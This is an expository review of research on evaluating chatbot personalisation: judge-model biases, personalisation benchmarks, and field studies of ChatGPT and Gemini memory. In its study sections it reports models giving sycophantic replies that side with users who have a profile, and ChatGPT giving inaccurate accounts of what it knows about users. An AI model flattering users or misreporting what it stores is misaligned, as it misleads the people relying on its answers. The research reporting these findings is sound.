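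Zhang and colleagues compared judges' ratings of replies that did and didn't explicitly mention a user's attributes. Several open models rated replies with mentions higher. Human annotators rated the two kinds almost equally, with a gap of 0.03 on a five-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies with mentions 0.39 lower. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own replies also favoured mentions most as judges (a correlation of 0.90, although from only five models). A company that uses the same model as chatbot and judge may therefore overlook the chatbot's faults.

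A reply can also be marked down unfairly for mentioning the user's preference. When Wang and colleagues measured whether models sided with a user's opinion, their instructions gave the worst mark to a reply that was heavily skewed or that "explicitly mentions the user's preference". A balanced assessment of Hegel that began by noting the user's admiration for him could score as badly as pure praise. Some of the replies they counted as sycophantic may therefore have only mentioned the user's opinion without siding with it.

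Hong and colleagues ran a swap test on a judge model. They took 1,000 requests from real users of a Chinese AI assistant, each with a short profile covering details such as age, region, education and how often the user gives feedback. Several assistants answered each request with and without the profile, and the judge compared the two replies. It preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5 per cent of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8 per cent when it could. Giving the judge a scrambled profile removed 57 per cent of this 7.7-point shift. So about 4.4 points came from the details of the right profile, and the other 3.3 came from showing the judge any profile at all.

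The basic safeguard is to hide from judges which condition produced each reply. In *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a program labels the replies at random and reveals the conditions only after the judges have finished. Before judging, they must pass a test in which they look for errors planted in ten pairs. Instructions to judges can also help. *SaliMory* (2026) instructs the judge not to count information the user has already given in the question, and to ask whether the personalisation improves the reply.

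These precautions fail if the reply mentions the profile, so the researcher must also delete such phrases. A stricter test is to give the judge one reply and five profiles, and ask which person the reply was written for. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. A warm opening such as "I know this is hard for you" doesn't help the judge, because it suits all five people equally. The question shouldn't point to any of them either. If the judge still picks Ruth much more than 20 per cent of the time, the advice itself must contain information about her. It may still be bad advice, like the earlier reply that told her to forget the figures.

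### Can judges tell good use from bad?

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges recognise when a chatbot has used a fact about the user properly. The benchmark has 403 invented scenarios, each with a conversation of about 27 turns, a final request and two replies. One reply uses the user's history properly, and the other is meant to be just as good except for one deliberate error. The judge reads one reply at a time and decides whether it uses the history properly, too little or too much.

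In one scenario, a mother asks whether her daughter could use a gym's nutrition station, and the faulty reply recommends it without mentioning the girl's severe peanut allergy. In another, a woman who rents out a holiday home asks whether she should check a restaurant's cancellation policy, and the faulty reply brings up her own strict policy as a host. In a third kind of error, the reply relies on the wrong fact or gives a fact the wrong weight. For example, a user who once insisted on online courses later says that partly online ones are fine, but the reply still rules them out. Such a reply uses one fact too much and another too little, so a verdict of either overuse or underuse counts as correct.

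Two graduate students judged 200 of the replies. The table shows how often they and four judge models recognised each kind of error, and how often they found fault with a good reply.

| Judge | Too little use | Too much use | Wrong fact or weight | Good replies faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
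| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The human raters almost always noticed when a reply neglected something important, while the model judges often missed it. But the human raters missed nearly half of the replies that used too much of the profile, and Kimi K2.5 caught more of them. Human ratings are therefore a doubtful standard for over-personalisation. Each column of errors covers only 24 to 40 replies, so small differences mean little. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but didn't publish its results separately. Newer models may do better.

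Across the whole benchmark, Kimi recognised 66.5 per cent of the errors. A judge that always answered "too much" would have recognised 67.7 per cent, but it would also have rejected every good reply, so a recognition rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

The models also labelled 26.6 per cent of the replies that used the history too little as using it too much. A developer who trusted those labels would tell the chatbot to use the profile less, which would make the fault worse.

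A judge, like the chatbot, needs the relevant part of the user's history. When the researchers deleted that part in 50 scenarios, the judges faulted 67.6 per cent of the good replies, up from 12.4 per cent. Deleting the same amount of unrelated conversation raised the figure only to 14.4 per cent. A judge given a short summary instead of the conversations the chatbot drew on may mistake good personalisation for invention.

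The judges did better when comparing replies than when scoring them separately. When they saw both replies together, they picked the right one 89.0 per cent of the time. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the right one got the higher score in only 63.0 per cent of pairs. Another 35.9 per cent were ties, and the faulty reply scored higher in only about 1 per cent. Breaking the ties at random would have brought the judges to 81 per cent, so most of the gap comes from the coarse scale. The pairs were also unusually clear-cut, since one reply was always right and the other contained a planted error, whereas Ruth's three possible replies differ in several ways at once.

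### Synthetic and real users

All the people in *PERSEVALBENCH* are invented, as in most of the experiments described so far. Zhang and colleagues examined what difference having real users makes at three stages: working out facts about a user from old chats, choosing the relevant facts, and writing the reply.

At the first stage, annotators checked attributes that a model had extracted from real conversations and from three synthetic collections. They rejected or doubted an additional 22 per cent of those from real conversations. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. In other cases, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as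 the user's own. These errors are rare in synthetic conversations because those are written to reveal the user's profile.

At the second stage, three people and five models decided which attributes were relevant to a request. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.43 between people, 0.60 between models, and 0.30 between people and models. The models therefore judged relevance similarly to one another but differently from people. Using several judge models, as Cahyono did for the safety warnings, reduces random mistakes but not mistakes that the models have in common.

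At the last stage, every judge model rated the personalised replies more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.33 among the annotators themselves. The annotators were rating replies to strangers and had no way to find out which of them was right.

### When judges and annotators agree

Some benchmarks report much better agreement. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4.1 reached a weighted kappa of 0.87 with human experts. The judge first compared each reply with a written statement of what the user intended, which is much easier than working out the intention. People can also agree almost perfectly on narrow questions. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a preference applied in each of 400 situations and gave the same answer in 99.25 per cent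 of them.

Agreement can fall sharply when the question is broader. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared long answers about code from the viewpoint of an invented user. They agreed only 40 per cent of the time on the personalised prompts, with a kappa of −0.17. The exact figure is unreliable, because it comes from only 24 items and several annotators admitted to skimming. But it is hard to judge on behalf of somebody else, especially when the replies are long.

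Even perfect agreement would show only that the observers understood the profile in the same way. For example, three annotators might read that Ruth gets anxious about money details and all prefer the reply with the fewest figures, but they would all be wrong if Ruth would rather see every number.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* that the two kinds of agreement can differ widely. They built a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests from papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and writes it. They first tested it with synthetic users and a judge model, after adjusting the judge's instructions until it agreed well with one of the researchers. On most measures, the judge matched that researcher's blind ratings 82 to 97 per cent of the time. The assistant did well in this test.

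Twenty-one computer scientists each tried the system for 90 minutes, using their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of its output. Their complaints included nine common faults that the earlier measures had missed. For example, some profiles presented a claim from one paper as true of all the person's work, some suggestions were too narrow, and some reports were too vague to be useful.

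The researchers then checked whether judge models could have predicted these complaints. Four models received the same material as the users, a description of the possible fault and six worked examples. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time (the majority-class baseline). None of the four did significantly better. The published percentages imply only about 20 to 40 complaints of each kind, so a judge would have had to beat the baseline by roughly 10 percentage points or more for the difference to be significant. The test could have missed a modest ability to predict satisfaction, but it found no evidence that any of the four judges could replace asking the users.

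### Replies based on people's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a larger test in which 87 people judged replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Each person also supplied a profile and a list of recent events. A model answered every question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none, and the person chose the better reply without knowing which one had used the memories. The researchers collected about 1,000 comparisons and kept 821 after checking their quality.

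They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instructions for using memories | Preferred reply with memories | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Pushing the model to use memories whenever possible seems to have made its replies less popular. Preferences also differed by model. Under the middle instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memories by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without memories by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent.

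These figures don't show how often memory helps in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions where memory had changed the reply most. The software chose memories by their similarity to the question, so poor retrieval may have caused some of the bad replies.

Judge models favoured replies with memories much more than the users themselves did. In 291 comparisons where users had a strong preference, they chose the reply with memories 45.0 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2 per cent of the time. Skywork, a reward model, chose it 81.1 per cent of the time when it could see the memories and 19.6 per cent when it couldn't, although the replies were the same. GPT-5.2 matched the user's choice in 57.9 per cent of cases, barely more than the 55.0 per cent it would have matched by always choosing the reply without memories.

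People's own choices vary as well. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68.0 per cent of the time, or 73.9 per cent when their first preference had been strong. A judge could still match people's choices more than 73.9 per cent of the time. If people depart at random from a settled preference, and equally often on both days, a repeat rate of 73.9 per cent implies that each choice matches that preference about 85 per cent of the time. A judge that knew the preference could therefore match about 85 per cent of the choices.

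Repeating the comparison is also one of the few ways to check ratings when each rater judges different material. In *PREFINE* (2025), each person rated stories tailored to them, so the researchers couldn't calculate the usual agreement between raters.

Observers can sometimes predict quite well which reply a user will prefer. Hong and colleagues collected 800 pairs of replies with a known or inferred user preference. Ten annotators picked the preferred reply 82.7 per cent of the time on average, while general-purpose judge models without the profile picked it 55 to 65 per cent of the time. A judge trained on users' choices reached 76.9 per cent without the profile and 81.9 per cent with it. Some of the preferences were guesses, because the researchers assumed that a user who asked for a new reply preferred the later one. Across 19 judges, the profile clearly helped only when the two replies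 differed in style.

A judge can also learn one person's taste from past decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* compares predictions based on a person's own earlier judgements with predictions based on other people's. The two barely differed with a single example, but the advantage of using the person's own judgements grew with more examples. For helpfulness, the advantage appeared in 20 of 21 people.

### Liking a reply and depending on a profile

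Even a perfect record of what users like would not show which replies depended on their profiles, because users with different profiles might all like a long reply with clear headings. In the study with 87 people, more headings and greater length were the best predictors of a strong preference for the reply with memories, ahead of the relevance of the memories. A scoring model that used only general features of the replies, such as length and layout, predicted 67.0 per cent of the choices. One that used only features related to memory predicted 62.5 per cent, and one that used both predicted 72.8 per cent.

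Users can also reject a reply that makes sensible use of their profile. One participant had to finish a presentation that day and asked when to work on it. The reply with memories put the main session at noon, because the profile listed that as the time the participant worked best. The other reply gave a more detailed plan with a rehearsal in the evening, and the participant thought it was much better.

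Asking raters separate questions helps distinguish how well a reply does the task from how well it fits the user. In their work on headlines, Liu and colleagues asked raters which text did the task better, which was closer to the user's style, and which they preferred overall.

Researchers can also combine ratings with a swap test. Ruth could compare a reply written with her profile and one written with Paul's, both from the same model and of similar length, without knowing which is which. If she usually picks her own, the profile has added something she values beyond length and a warm tone. The 87 participants only compared replies with and without memories, so we can't tell whether their choices were influenced by their own details or by other ways the memories changed the reply.

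An anxious house buyer could judge the answers in Cahyono's experiment only by what she saw in them. She might prefer the one that left out the waiting period for flood cover, because she wouldn't know it was missing.

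## What users of deployed chatbots actually receive

Most of the experiments described so far used invented users or prompts that researchers had assembled. In a real account, the company's software determines what to store and when to pass it to the model. A few studies have looked at what people receive under these conditions, although researchers outside the company can control much less of the experiment.

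### The same questions in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted the same 13 questions into their own account, using a new chat each time, and copied the replies into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films, credit cards or companies the user might like. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, the connection programmers use. These calls were stateless, meaning the model received the question but no information about a user.

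When the question was about companies, stateless replies recommended Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent. In users' own accounts, the figures were 35 and 37 per cent.

To measure variety, the researchers took 100 replies from each source, which made 500 recommendations. They counted how many different options appeared, from a minimum of 5 to a maximum of 500. They also calculated how often, on average, replies included each of the five most popular options. The last measure was entropy,

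H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the 500 recommendations that went to option *i*. Entropy is 1.61 if every reply lists the same five options and 6.21 if all 500 recommendations are different. On all three measures and all nine questions, replies from users' accounts varied more than stateless ones.

The researchers also simulated personalisation by putting a stranger's old conversation before the question, chosen either at random or for its relevance, or by giving the model an invented profile. Each invented profile combined a random description, such as a mayor improving a village's public health, with five unrelated facts, such as having eight grandchildren. These profiles tended to produce the most variety, even more than the real accounts. This is less surprising given that the model always received a detailed and unusual profile for these simulated users, whereas 162 of the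 400 real ChatGPT users had no saved memories.

### What else could make the replies differ

The accounts differed in more than their profiles. Replies also vary by chance, and each participant asked each question only once. Location matters too, and a chatbot can work out roughly where someone is from their internet connection, without a stored profile. In *Personalization Double Binds*, a companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, users said that 59 per cent of ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations and 81 per cent of Gemini's were local, excluding replies that listed only chain restaurants.

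Another reason for caution is that, across users' accounts, the chatbot gave all four possible answers to one of the knowledge questions, although the right answer doesn't depend on a user's tastes or history. The researchers had chosen the questions because stateless answers to them also varied, so some of this variation was probably ordinary error.

A chatbot's website can also give different answers from its API, even without a stored profile. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using new accounts with memory and chat history switched off. The websites' answers were 3.4 percentage points less accurate on average, and answers to repeated questions agreed slightly less often. When the researchers added copies of the companies' hidden instructions, which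 circulate online, to the API requests, the API's consistency moved closer to that of the websites, but the difference in accuracy hardly changed.

These differences are much smaller than the fall in Tesla's share, but most of the test questions have one right answer, while a request for companies has hundreds. Hidden instructions applied to every account could make the model replace Tesla with another company, but they would not explain why the lists differed between accounts. A model update during the two months of data collection could explain that, as could a trial in which the chatbot's company gave different versions to different users.

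The study's procedure may also have affected the profiles. Participants had to switch memory on, and the survey invited ChatGPT users to fill in their custom instructions. Half of those who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in or create an account, so those who finished may have been more regular users. The researchers also checked 50 of the chat links that participants had supplied. Of the 32 that worked and led to the right question, four showed earlier conversation in what should have been a new chat.

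### Differences that follow the user

Better evidence of profile dependence comes from replies that vary with who the user is. All users pasted the same words, so chance or a model update should not give men and women different answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues checked this by shuffling the users' genders 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. Both chatbots clearly suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender, but most other comparisons by gender or race showed no clear difference.

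Dating app recommendations show that a reply can look personal without fitting the user. Stateless GPT-4o mini never suggested an app aimed at queer users, but ChatGPT recommended Grindr, which is mainly for queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. Of the 77 queer ChatGPT users, 14 (18 per cent) got an app aimed at queer people. Since at most 14 of the 60 Grindr recommendations went to queer users, at least 46 went to the other 323 users (14 per cent). The suggestions therefore had little to do with users' orientation.

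Results from simulated users were very different. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6 per cent of simulated White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black. A swap test that states a trait outright in the prompt can therefore greatly exaggerate how much replies differ between real users. The political-persona study described earlier was closer to ordinary use because it used custom instructions and saved memories, but its users were also invented.

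### Switching memory on and off

A stronger design compares each user with themselves. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot eight times for a list of five companies, using a new chat each time, all on the same day. Memory is on for four of the chats and off for the other four, in random order. Her location, subscription and habits stay the same, and a model update would be as likely to affect one condition as the other.

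It isn't enough to count how often Tesla appears. Memory might make the chatbot recommend Tesla more often to Paul and less often to Ruth, and the average would not change. The researcher can instead count how many companies each pair of Ruth's lists has in common. With invented figures for 100 users, the average might look like this:

| Pair of lists | Companies in common, out of five |
|---|---|
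| Same user, same memory setting | 3.8 |
| Same user, one list with memory on and one with it off | 2.9 |
| Two different users, both with memory off | 3.5 |
| Two different users, both with memory on | 2.3 |

If memory had no effect, the first two figures would be about equal, so the difference of 0.9 measures its influence. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher shuffles the "on" and "off" labels within each user and recalculates it many times. One user is not enough for this test, because there are only 70 ways to label four of eight replies "on", and swapping all the labels gives the same result. Even the clearest pattern could therefore arise by chance one time in 35.

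The last two rows help explain the kind of variety found in the field study. With memory off, lists from different users differ a little more than lists from the same user, perhaps because of location. Turning memory on makes lists from different users differ much more.

An experiment with another kind of memory shows why the repeats matter. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether a small coding agent solved more tasks when reminded of its last finding. In one comparison, the reminder seemed to raise its success rate by 6.3 percentage points, but two runs without the reminder differed by the same amount. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it.

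The on-off design has its own weaknesses. With memory on, the chatbot may save something from the first test question and use it in the next, so the tester needs to check for new memories after each reply. Turning memory off may also leave custom instructions or location in place. Deleting the profile may not be more reliable. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found chatbots bringing up memories that users had deleted.

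### A diary companion with changing memory

In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 users talked to Luke, a diary companion based on GPT-4.1-mini, from November 2025 to February 2026. For each of the 1,872 sessions, the software randomly chose one of seven memory settings. The simplest gave Luke only a summary of past conversations, and the others added old messages to this summary, up to the whole history.

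More memory made Luke much better at answering questions about the past. Accuracy on standard tests rose from 19.7 per cent with the summary to 70.1 per cent with the full history. But users' satisfaction hardly changed, with the average for every setting within 0.06 standard deviations of that for the summary alone. Since Luke always had the summary, this shows only that adding to it made little difference to satisfaction, not that memory is useless.

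One reason is that memory seldom came up. Luke or the user visibly referred to an earlier conversation in only 1.4 per cent of the user's turns. The researchers collected 72 moments when users themselves referred to one, for example by saying they would listen to the music Luke had recommended. With the full history, the model could answer 78.8 per cent of direct questions about what the users meant, but only 22.2 per cent of its natural replies showed that it remembered. In the music example, it wished the user a peaceful moment and named none of the artists.

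Satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher in sessions where Luke did pick up such a reference. That figure comes from only 48 sessions, and the researchers didn't control which references Luke picked up, so something else about those conversations may have pleased the users.

### What people want personalised

In the companion survey, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 people which replies they would want a chatbot to personalise. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests. The most popular was what to make for dinner, at 66 per cent, followed by what to say about one's strengths and weaknesses in a job interview, at 63 per cent. Only 21 per cent wanted personalised help with Python code. People were keener on personalised advice about travel and jobs than about technology or law.

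Seven of the requests also appeared in the field study. To measure how much the chatbots personalised, the researchers took the five most common recommendations for each request, averaged the percentages of users who received each one, and subtracted that average from 100 per cent. By this measure, the chatbots generally personalised more than people wanted, except when recommending dating apps and cuisines. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users and Ethiopian food to four.

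The result for cuisines is convincing, because a chatbot that gives almost everyone the same list can't be adapting much to their tastes. The apparent excess of personalisation elsewhere is doubtful, because the measure counts all variety as personalisation. If a chatbot ignored its users and picked five films at random from a list of 100, it would score about 95 per cent. The study also compares the share of people who want personalisation with the share of recommendations that are unusual, and these needn't match even in an ideal system. The comparison doesn't show whether the people who wanted personalised films got them.

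Before the 13 questions, 91 per cent of the ChatGPT users said they would use the memory feature, but afterwards only 26 per cent chose to keep personalisation on. The survey may have influenced that choice, because it had just taken them through their stored memories and offered instructions for switching the feature off.

### What the stored profiles contain

Even a chatbot that uses the stored profile well will give poor advice if the profile is wrong. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated to the study. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

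ChatGPT had saved the entry without an explicit request in 96 per cent of cases. The researchers looked for requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". They may have missed some requests, because the terms they list are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates.

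Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the entries as directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure measures overlap in wording. On average, about 84 per cent of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's earlier messages or memories. An entry can share most of its words with a conversation and still get the meaning wrong, and a mistaken memory would make any later entry that repeated it look grounded.

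A judge model's ratings are more informative. It rated 77 per cent of the entries as things users had said, either directly or in other words. It rated another 14 per cent as following logically from what they had said, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. The 65 users had about 32 entries each, so on average about three per user had weak support or none. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for a friend. Some ratings were probably too low, because the judge had no access to files that users had uploaded.

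Nobody asked the users whether the entries were true. In the field study, one participant complained that everything in ChatGPT's saved memories about them was wrong, including their name and age. Dash and colleagues also found 153 entries that recorded an emotion, which may have been temporary.

Asking the chatbot what information it has about the user is unreliable. In the field study, 251 ChatGPT users had supplied their name in the settings, but ChatGPT told 97 of them that it didn't know their name. It also gave a name to 36 users who hadn't supplied one, and 15 of those names were wrong.

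### Two weeks of real conversations

Researchers can use real histories and still control the prompt if they collect the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a study chatbot, based on GPT 4.1 Mini, for their ordinary questions over two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the user was at fault. The accounts were adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

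Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
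| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the conversations didn't. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information. Giving the model the same instruction with another student's profile would have tested this. The effect did not clearly vary with the student's gender or politics, or with how well the model had inferred their personality. That suggests a general tendency to side with anyone who has a profile, whereas PRISK's models changed their opinions to match the opinion in the profile.

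Content mattered more for politics. The students rated how closely policy explanations that models wrote with and without access to their conversations reflected their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no clear difference. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the more its explanations matched the student's views, by up to about half a point on a four-point scale. Few other studies have had users judge the match themselves. A close match may still be a fault if the user wanted a neutral explanation.

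The profiles in this experiment came from the researchers' own software. ChatGPT's and Gemini's memory features aren't available through the API, so the results can't show how much those products flatter their users.

### A company's own swap test

Companies don't face this obstacle. OpenAI researchers ran an early swap test on real requests in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They drew on 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT subscribers and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They used only the first message of each chat, so they didn't have to rerun whole conversations.

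A judge model looked for pairs of replies that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Suppose a request for "ECE" projects can mean early childhood education or electrical engineering, and the chatbot picks each meaning half the time whatever the user's name. By chance, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones, which gives zero when the name has no effect.

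For gender, the remaining rate was below 0.1 per cent of pairs on random English requests. It was higher for some tasks, and exceeded 2 per cent when users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a story. The quality of replies did not clearly differ between men's and women's names. The result is reassuring about unwanted dependence on a name, but does not show whether ChatGPT makes good use of a name or anything else in a profile.

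Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same messages because those messages are private. OpenAI has published how it inserts custom instructions into the prompt, so others can run similar tests with invented profiles or public chats. They still can't move one person's stored memories into another's account, see which memories the software selected for a reply, or hold the model version fixed. Companies' terms of service may also forbid the automated queries that a large test requires.

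Recent outside audits have therefore concentrated on what a user can see from an account. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited memory in commercial AI agents for privacy risks, but leaves open whether users intended the information they shared to be used to personalise later replies. Wang, Ho and Koyejo have asked companies to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble real profiles. A company could also answer a random sample of consenting users' questions both with and without memory, let the users choose between the two replies, and publish the totals without releasing any conversations.
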